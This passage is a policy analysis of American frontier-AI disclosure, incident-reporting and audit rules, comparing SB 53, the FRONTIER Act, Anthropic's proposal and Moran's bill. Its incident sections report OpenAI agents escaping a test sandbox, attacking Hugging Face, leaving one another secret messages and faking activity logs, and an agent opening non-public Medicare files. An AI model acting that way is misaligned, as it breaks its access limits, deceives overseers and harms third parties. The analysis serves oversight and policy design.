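All the American texts let developers redact the published documents. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, and to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, keep the removed text for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Anthropic proposes similar grounds but adds that developers should redact only as much as necessary.

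Anthropic would also limit how much developers can redact from risk reports. Someone who reads only the public version should still be able to follow most of the reasoning and "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all of the developer's information.

The biological-weapons example shows why this test matters. It estimated one extra attack every 500 years if the safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, but one every 125 years if they stop only six. Suppose the developer's testers find that the safeguards stop six in ten, and the developer removes that number from what it publishes as a detail of its risk-prevention mechanisms. A reader who assumes nine in ten will underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

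The FRONTIER Act seems to allow this redaction, as long as the developer notes it and the rest of the report does not create a false impression. Anthropic's test probably does not allow it. The developer could still withhold how its scanner works and which tricks defeat it, but would have to publish the failure rate or at least the resulting estimate. The proposal does not define "similar", so readers could disagree about whether one attack in 500 years and one in 125 are similar conclusions.

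Readers cannot apply this test themselves, because they do not know what the developer removed. Anthropic would have the outside evaluator read the full text and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Under Secretary, who could compare the two copies of a transparency report and set standards for justifying redactions. But the bill gives the Under Secretary a specific procedure for reviewing overbroad redactions only in outside assessments. For an unjustified redaction in a transparency report or safety framework, the Under Secretary might have to ask the Attorney General to sue.

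The unredacted copies also create a security problem, because together they would describe the known weaknesses of every frontier model in the country. The bill exempts outside assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, but its transparency section has no matching exemption for these copies. The Act's general exemptions for trade secrets and classified material would protect much of the text, and Congress could easily remove any doubt about the rest by adding an explicit exemption.

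California requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years but does not require them to send it to the state. According to Mondaq, the version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 required developers to keep the text for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. That is a better rule than a fixed five years from publication, because a model may stay in use for a long time and investigators are most likely to want the original after something goes wrong.

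### False statements

Unlike a redaction, a false statement doesn't show readers that information is missing. The proposed laws differ considerably on which false statements they would punish.

| Statement | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly false test result in a system card | Prohibited | Prohibited, if material | Prohibited |
| Knowingly false claim, in a press interview, to have followed the safety framework | Not covered by the publication rule | Prohibited for large developers, if material | Prohibited |
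| Knowingly wrong list of supported languages | Prohibited | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The FRONTIER Act's ban on false public statements covers only transparency reports. Separate provisions punish false information in some filings with the government. In a transparency report, a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" about any required subject, however trivial. Publishing nine reassuring test results and leaving out an alarming tenth would probably violate the ban.

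Suppose a large developer's safety framework promises two weeks of attacks to test its safeguards, but the developer stops after three days and tells a newspaper that it followed the framework. The government could punish it under the FRONTIER Act for not following the framework, but the lie to the newspaper would not be a separate violation. The gap is wider for companies in the bill's lowest tier. If such a company published a safety framework voluntarily, it would have no legal duty to follow it and could lie about doing so without violating the bill. Consumer-protection or securities law might apply, but proving such a case would take more work.

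Anthropic's proposed ban would also cover false statements about compliance with the safety framework, and developers would have to certify their compliance to the agency every year. The company argued in 2025 that with such a ban, existing whistleblower protections could apply to employees who report lies about compliance, because they would be reporting a violation of law.

Anthropic's proposal would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements", but it is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to "materially misleading". If it does not, a developer could be liable for an honest but misleading summary. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both protect statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

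The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause could also replace California's broader ban with the bill's narrower one. Trahan's later outline would set only a minimum standard, so California's more protective rule would have a good chance of surviving.

### How good voluntary disclosure has been

Two studies from December 2025 measured what companies published before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all of the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or to state which capabilities would make them pause development.

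*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a wider range of disclosures, using 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover how the companies build their models, the models themselves and their use. The average score was only about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The drop overstates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers added new indicators and new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

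Neither study shows how safely a company behaves, since a firm may have strict rules it does not publish or may ignore the excellent ones it does. Stelling and her colleagues work for SaferAI, which advocates stronger risk management, and a company could reasonably dispute some of their criteria. Still, the results make it hard to argue that market pressure alone produces full disclosure.

The new duties would fix only some of the gaps. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require thresholds but don't require them to be numerical, so a company could comply and still fail the criterion that almost everyone failed in 2025. The transparency index found that companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. None of the three catastrophic-risk documents has to include information about either. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires summaries of training data. *11 AI Bills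 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws that the June discussion draft would have preempted.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to rules that make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. A model's release date or its score on a test would probably meet that description. An estimate of the chance that the model contributes to 10,000 deaths might not, because experts disagree about such estimates and the developer may not believe the risk exists.

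Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, strengthen this objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses write reports on whether their products could expose children to harmful material, even though the reports went to the state confidentially. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court reached a similar conclusion about a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

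Defenders of the AI laws can distinguish both cases. The laws in those cases pushed companies to take positions on which lawful speech is harmful, whereas a catastrophic-risk report is about whether a product can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The government's interest in preventing mass deaths is about as strong as a government interest can be. And companies that sell shares to the public have long had to describe the risks to their business, which involves a good deal of opinion.

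The wording of a disclosure duty affects how likely it is to survive a legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 mostly require a developer to report the assessments it made under its own safety framework, which is close to stating facts about what it did. Anthropic's risk report would require the developer to publish its own view of its residual risk. That makes it the most useful of the three documents and probably the easiest to challenge. A cautious drafter could require the underlying test results and assumptions in a separate provision, so that developers would still have to publish them if a court struck down the duty to give an opinion.

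### Help to attackers, and paperwork

Publishing what a model can do may also help people who want to misuse it. A terrorist could learn which chatbot gives the best help with pathogens and which has the weakest safeguards. Redaction removes most of this danger, because a developer can publish a success rate without the questions, the answers or the method used to get past the safeguards.

Under Anthropic's test, a developer whose safeguards stopped only six attackers in ten would have to make the weakness fairly clear, which could help other attackers. It would usually be best to fix the safeguards before release. If testers found the weakness later, the developer could reasonably delay publishing for a short time while it made repairs, as long as it told the agency at once. Hiding the weakness for longer would mainly protect the developer, because determined attackers can test a public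 chatbot themselves.

Another objection is that companies will produce long documents that change nothing. Large companies can hire people to write 200 pages in which an important result is hard to find. The FRONTIER Act would require a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare companies, but researchers also need comparable tests, and the bill does not guarantee those.

Publication is still useful when someone acts on it. An employee can compare a published promise with what happens at work, a customer can choose the safer product, and a researcher can notice that a failure rate has doubled since the previous model. Disclosure is also one of the few duties with broad support. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat quoted by Saxena, said that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have backing from both large developers and safety advocates. Companies may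 support disclosure partly because it is easy to comply with and does not restrict their decisions, which is a good reason not to treat it as a substitute for stricter duties.

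## What developers must report to the government

Developers would send some information only to a government agency, including prompt notice of serious incidents, assessments of the models they use internally, and details of their security. California's incident-reporting rule is already in force, but two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show that it leaves out a lot.

### What counts as an incident

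The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

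Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors both start from this list. Anthropic would require developers to report stolen weights even if no one is injured, but keeps the injury condition for loss of control. The bill text on Rep. Trahan's website drops the condition for both and does not define "loss of control".

California's condition for reporting stolen weights is hard to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer would not have to tell the state until someone had been hurt, and by then it would be too late to do much about the theft.

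The *AI Incident Reporting Act* would cover much more. Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9477 on 25 June 2026. A developer would have to report a model's attempts, successful or not, to deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access. It would also have to report some dangerous capabilities before anyone misused them, and near misses in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm.

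One clause in Moran's bill would probably apply to very few models. It covers a model that speeds up AI research "when unprompted", but engineers nearly always tell a model what to work on. Even a model that did the work of a hundred researchers might never meet that condition if it worked only on instruction.

| Event | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
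| Hackers copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee opens the weights without permission but copies nothing | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| A model escapes control without deceiving its developer, and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| A model hides its actions from its developer, showing greater catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests show that a model would help novices make a biological weapon | No | No | No | Yes |

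### Deadlines and when they start

| Text | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 15 days | Discovering the incident, or facts supporting a reasonable belief in it | A designated agency, which shares it with other federal agencies and national laboratories |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
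| FRONTIER Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering the incident | Law enforcement |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
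| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

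When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer sees on 1 June that agents in a test are contacting an unknown computer, and assumes a bug is the cause. On 20 June she finds that the agents had escaped. In California, the developer could count its 15 days from 20 June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could argue that the evidence from 1 June already supported a reasonable belief, which would make the report due on 4 June.

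The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour rule may also contain a drafting mistake. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, which requires a report only to law enforcement. Under a literal reading, a developer that told law enforcement about a model that was about to cause deaths would never have to report it to the Under Secretary. Congress could fix this by requiring the report to law enforcement in addition to the one to the Under Secretary.

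A first report can be short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act's list is similar, though the Under Secretary could add to it. Moran's bill would also require any known causes and safeguard failures, with supplemental reports as the developer learns more. This approach seems better suited to a short deadline, because a company rarely understands a break-in after three days.

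A developer could have to report the same incident to several governments. To reduce duplication, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and developers can then comply with that rule instead. If the FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause displaced the state rules, state attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal reports.

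### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law's loss-of-control category did not apply because no one was killed or injured.

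KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also attributes the gap to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the exclusion applies only to deception in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

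SB 53 may have required a report after all, although OpenAI might not have known about the faked logs by 20 July. The state could still argue that agents looking for the answers to a test do not show "materially increased catastrophic risk", but this argument is weak. About 700 agents joined the attack, and a group that can cooperate on a break-in and hide the evidence could do much more damage if it had a different goal.

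Anthropic's proposal has the same injury condition and deception clause, so it would leave the same doubt. It probably would not have required Anthropic to report its own breaches of three organizations during misconfigured tests either. In fairness, Anthropic published its definition in June, before either company had disclosed its breaches.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report to the Under Secretary by 23 July, because the agents that left its test and attacked another company were out of control in the ordinary sense. Moran's bill would probably have required a report to the Secretary of Commerce by 27 July. The bill excludes behavior that appears solely because a test was designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had not designed its test to elicit such an attack.

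The EU Code's five-day deadline may well have applied too, because OpenAI has signed the Code and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED, so the government heard about this attack even though OpenAI had no clear duty to report it. An earlier report might have been more useful, because officials could have asked whether the test environment was secure before the attack happened. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity supported a reasonable belief that OpenAI had lost control of a model, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report weeks before the attack.

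### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September.

Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's proposal would treat the agent's access to the files as a reportable loss of control unless it injured someone. The deception clause would apply only if the agent had misled OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk, and opening files does not by itself show that.

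Whether the FRONTIER Act would require a report depends on what "loss of control" means. The term arguably covers an agent that opened files against its instructions, but arguably not one that followed a careless instruction or found a page left unprotected. Moran's bill is clearer because it covers attempts to obtain unauthorized access, but OpenAI could still argue that an agent that came across the files by accident made no such attempt.

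If the event was reportable, a report on 10 September would have been late under both the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill, even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August, the most favorable date for the company. The deadlines would then have been 3 September under the FRONTIER Act and 7 September under Moran's bill. Under a 15-day rule, the report would have been on time if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

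| Text, if it had applied | Hugging Face: reportable, and by when? | Medicare: reportable, and by when? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state says no; arguably yes for deception, within 15 days of discovering it | No, without injury or qualifying deception |
| Anthropic's proposal | Same doubt as SB 53 | No, without injury or qualifying deception |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, by 23 July | Unclear; by 3 September at the latest |
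| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, by 27 July | Probably, by 7 September at the latest |

As the state reads SB 53, shortening California's reporting deadline from 15 days to one hour would not have produced a report in either case. If the loss-of-control clause did not include the words "causing death or bodily injury", the 15-day deadline would probably have produced a report on Hugging Face by 4 August.

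Neither change would have shortened the delay in the Medicare case much, because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for at least 44 days. Every American deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can comply while knowing little about what they do.

OpenAI has suggested a partial remedy. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but the requirement would cover an incident like the Medicare one only if the agent was in training or evaluation at the time. Unless California also changed its definition of an incident, developers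 might discover more breaches that they still did not have to report.

None of the American incident-reporting rules expressly requires the developer to tell the victim. A report to the Commerce Department would reach Australia only if someone in the US government passed it on.

### Defining loss of control

Because the FRONTIER Act doesn't define the term, the Under Secretary and the courts would have to decide much of what it covers. Some experts object to using it even for the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system that was carrying out its assigned task, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

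Her objection matters for the law because a developer could almost always deny a loss of control if the term means that a model has developed aims of its own. The developer could also argue that it had kept control, since it could still have switched the agents off. A reporting rule should not depend on settling either argument, because the damage to Hugging Face was the same whatever caused the agents' behavior.

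If the definition were very broad, a small agency could easily miss the serious incidents among the minor ones. If a company ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 went beyond its instructions, the company would have to report ten incidents a day, and most might be as minor as a deleted folder.

Congress could instead define loss of control by what the model does. The definition could cover a model that enters a system without the system owner's permission, disables its own monitoring or keeps running after someone tries to stop it. Developers could log minor cases and report them quarterly. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify for prompt reporting, and so would the Medicare case if the agent lacked permission to open the files.

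There may already have been many serious cases. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

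Bonta's figure is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and it may mix serious events with trivial ones. But if even a quarter of the 80 were break-ins or escapes, California's definition misses most of what the state would want to know. The lawsuit shows that general law can apply to an incident that a developer did not have to report, though in this case it was applied only four months later.

### Models that developers use internally

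The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. These summaries could give an agency earlier warning than incident reports, which cover what has already gone wrong.

California's SB 53 lets a developer choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing the state, while the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary's agreement. SB 53 also requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to send. The FRONTIER Act refers to "an assessment", which suggests that the developer must make one.

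Some researchers think much of the danger comes from companies' internal use of their own models. A company's newest model may be its most capable, and staff may use it for months before any customer does, possibly with weaker safeguards and access to the company's code. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use its best models to automate AI research and make very rapid progress without outsiders seeing it. They also warned that a model with hidden aims could use its access to company systems to influence later models.

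Misuse is less of a risk while a model is used only internally, because far fewer potential attackers can reach it than after public release. A novice who wants to make a pathogen cannot use a model that only a few thousand employees can access. Reporting on internal use therefore matters most for loss of control and automated research, and much less for biological weapons. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), also lists AI that fully automates AI research among the challenges California still has to address.

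If automated research does speed up progress, quarterly summaries may come too late. Suppose a developer files a summary on 1 April and gives its engineers a much stronger model the next day. The government might not hear about that model until July, by which time the model could have helped build its successor. A short notice when internal use begins would prevent this delay and add little work, because the developer is supposed to have reviewed the model's risks by then.

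### Certification, registration and security

Anthropic proposes a yearly certificate of compliance that would carry civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent and relies on its yearly compliance audit instead.

Certification adds little work, and someone has to check the facts before signing. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify financial reports personally. Anthropic's proposal is weaker because the company certifies rather than an individual, although the company's published safety framework must name an accountable officer. Requiring that officer's signature would be an easy improvement. The proposal also doesn't specify what a developer should do if it broke one promise and kept all the others. Requiring a list of violations would be better than making the company choose between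 a false certificate and none.

Unlike Anthropic's proposal, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a yearly statement and pay a fee. The statement would give its names, offices, owners and three contacts, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies. Registration would not be a license, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to reject a complete statement.

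Private developers would have to disclose much more about their owners than publicly traded ones. A private developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or who did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would have to name only owners of 50% or more, so it could leave out a foreign government's fund with a 30% stake. Officials could probably still find that stake in securities filings.

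Companies in the bill's lowest tier must report incidents but do not have to register. The Under Secretary might not know that such a company exists, and would have no contact there to call if one of its models attacked someone.

Anthropic's proposal would require developers to report more about security than the FRONTIER Act would. Developers would have to give the agency detailed documentation of their security program on request. They would also have to run regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, and tell the agency the categories of weakness found and their progress in fixing them. The FRONTIER Act has no provision for reporting such results to the government.

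If developers report only the categories of flaws they find, government files will not contain a list of exploitable flaws for hackers to steal. But "three access-control flaws, two fixed" could describe minor problems or an open route to the model weights, so officials would need to use their right to request more information. Anthropic's list of what to test covers weights, algorithmic secrets, training infrastructure and insider threats, but does not expressly mention the environments in which developers test dangerous models, such as the one where the Hugging Face attack began.

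### Employees as a source

An agency that relies on developers' reports will learn only about incidents that developers recognize and choose to report. Employees are often the only other people who know about these incidents. Mission Local reports that in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

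California's SB-53 creates whistleblower protections only for "certain employees" of frontier developers (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53*), namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed this group and weakened the safeguards.

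This rule would protect a safety researcher who reported a catastrophic danger, but it might not protect a network technician who reported agents contacting an outside computer. California's general whistleblower law would help the technician if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law, but that belief could be hard to defend for an incident that the state itself considers outside SB 53.

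Anthropic's proposal would protect employees and contractors who report in good faith, require anonymous internal reporting channels, and prohibit contracts that restrict such reports. Restrictive contracts are a concern in this industry; in 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that had put former employees' equity at risk if they criticized the company.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Any member of the public, including a developer's employees, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but the bill would not stop the developer from firing an employee if it found out she had reported one. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but not the public's. The bill should at least require someone to read the public's reports, since an employee's report may be the only sign that a developer has concealed something.

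### Keeping the reports secret

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public-records law. Anthropic proposes a similar exemption for incident reports, and Moran's bill would exempt them from federal and state disclosure laws. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials who need the information, but only the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would protect incident reports and the unredacted copies of published documents from public disclosure.

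There are good reasons to keep these reports secret, at least at first. A report may describe a flaw that the developer has not fixed, and a developer that expects its report to become public will have its lawyers remove anything useful.

Moran's bill goes further to encourage candor. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. Similarly, pilots can report many safety problems to NASA without the aviation regulator using the report to punish them. The bill makes exceptions for preventing a risk to public safety and for enforcing the reporting duty, and prosecutors could still use evidence they obtained independently.

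The restriction could still delay emergency action. If the government learned from a report that a model was dangerous and wanted to suspend it, the government and the developer could dispute whether the suspension was forbidden regulation or prevention of a risk to the public. A court might need weeks to decide, so Congress should state explicitly that emergency measures may rely on the reports.

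The argument against secrecy is that outsiders could not tell whether the agency had done anything. Customers would not learn that a product had attacked someone, and other developers might repeat the mistake. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires AI developers to tell the public about an escaped model.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting because the company sets the limits. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate the July attack, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

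California law and the FRONTIER Act both provide for yearly government reports with anonymized, aggregated information. California's reports start in January 2027, and the bill's would start by January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, the reports may have to be very vague to hide the companies' identities. If a report gave only the number of incidents, for example, other developers would learn almost nothing about how to prevent them.

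A better compromise would be to keep each report confidential until the developer had fixed the flaw or 90 days had passed, whichever came first, and then publish a redacted version. Officials could extend the period if publication would still put people at risk. Other developers could then learn from the reports, as airlines and manufacturers learn from the findings that the National Transportation Safety Board publishes on individual crashes.

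## Independent evaluation and audit

Developers write nearly all of the documents and incident reports described so far, so readers have to take much of their content on trust. An outside reviewer can check whether a developer followed its safety framework (a compliance audit) or judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough (an adequacy assessment).

A developer could promise to test each new model with one afternoon of multiple-choice biology questions, then run the questions on every model, keep the scores and have a senior manager sign them. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, but an adequacy assessor should fail the developer, because a short quiz cannot show how much a model helps novices in a laboratory.

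A more careful developer can do worse in a compliance audit. If it promises to test its safeguards with two weeks of attacks and stops after twelve days, its auditor may have to report a deviation, even though twelve days of attacks reveal much more than a quiz does. Where a compliance audit is the only outside check, developers have a reason to promise less.

King compares the audit to a professor glancing at an essay to check that it answers the question, and the assessment to judging whether the essay's argument is sound. The assessment is the laborious part, and he thinks the FRONTIER Act is right to require it only for the very largest developers.

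### Which check each American text requires

| Text | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | None; the developer certifies its own compliance | An outside evaluator reviews the risk report and gives its own view of the four risks | Within six months of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Yearly | None | A year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Yearly | By a licensed IVO, at least every six months | Audit as above; IVO up to a year after the first license |
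| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly | None | 1 January 2028 |
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | None | None | Not applicable |

Anthropic's proposal would require each covered developer to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the developer's most capable models, and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the report's reasoning, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagrees with the developer about the level of risk.

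Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would publish its own conclusions, and the developer generally could not restrict them except to protect confidential information. The FRONTIER Act leaves publication and redaction to the developer. However, Anthropic's proposal sets no deadline for the review and doesn't define "regularly". If the evaluator took five months to review a report issued every six months, its objections would appear only a month before the next report.

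The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditor would have a narrower job and follow more detailed rules. Under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, the auditor must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with its safety framework, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor would sign the results, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

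The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full audit. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a redacted copy, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything published with redactions. Congress should require the unredacted copy, since a developer could otherwise black out the deviations that matter most.

Developer B, the invented company with little revenue and $1.5 billion in spending, would need only the compliance audit. Nobody outside the company would have to judge the merits of its safety framework. Developer C would need both an audit and an IVO.

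### One IVO assessment, with its deadlines

To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests, metrics and methods. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate. A very large developer would then hire a licensed IVO of its choice to apply the bill's benefit-risk test.

Suppose the IVO delivers a report on Developer C on 1 March 2029. The latest permitted dates for the remaining steps would be:

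| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections |
| 22 March | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | The developer files its response and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the March report |

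Sending the report to both recipients at once prevents the developer from holding back a bad result while it argues with the IVO. But the bill does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, and most of the bargaining could happen then. Requiring the IVO to keep its drafts and disclose major changes would help.

The developer has to publish the report of 1 March but not the opinion of 22 March. The public could therefore learn that the IVO had found a serious weakness without learning that it considered the developer's promised fix inadequate.

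A faster procedure applies when new information overturns an earlier finding. If the IVO decided on 1 June that Developer C's safeguards no longer worked, it would have to send a supplemental report by 8 June. The developer would reply by 15 June, the IVO would give its opinion by 22 June, and the developer would file both with the Under Secretary by 29 June. The publication rule covers only the regular reports, so customers might not learn of the new finding until the next regular report.

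If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. Most bad findings would be less urgent. The bill requires a developer to describe its response to the IVO's recommendations but does not itself require the developer to follow them. The Under Secretary's regulations, which do not yet exist, must specify when corrective action is mandatory.

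Fathom otherwise praises the bill, but it most wants to improve it by giving the government more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The first assessment could also come more than two years after the bill passes. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client on 1 April 2028, very large developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until about October 2029. Anthropic's deadline for engaging an evaluator would have passed on 1 January 2028. The bill sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to license anyone, so an official who disliked the system could postpone it by not licensing any IVOs.

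### Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois has already enacted SB 315, which requires a yearly compliance audit of large developers only. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year later than most of the act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the later start gives developers time to build a compliance program.

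Of the three invented developers, only C would need an Illinois audit. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements for publishing audit results, so people outside Illinois could learn from them too. It would still be a compliance audit, and the developer with the one-afternoon biology quiz could pass it.

The June discussion draft in the House went further and would have required large developers to undergo IVO audits twice a year, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act keeps the twice-yearly assessment for very large developers and gives the tier below the lighter yearly audit. Developer B is in that lower tier, so it would face less scrutiny under the bill than a large developer would have under the draft.

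California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one to assess catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for independence and integrity. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, under the Government Operations Agency, to assess AI systems. According to a California State Senate press release, the scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January.

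An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. One set would have covered compliance with existing law, and the other, stricter set would have covered safety practices that go well beyond it. Assessors judging whether a developer's safety practices are adequate need a standard like the stricter one, because without it each assessor has to decide for itself what counts as good enough.

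The two states' laws could work well together. Illinois will create demand for auditors, and California will have a registry of people who claim to be qualified. A developer that needed an audit under Illinois law could choose someone from the registry, though it would not have to.

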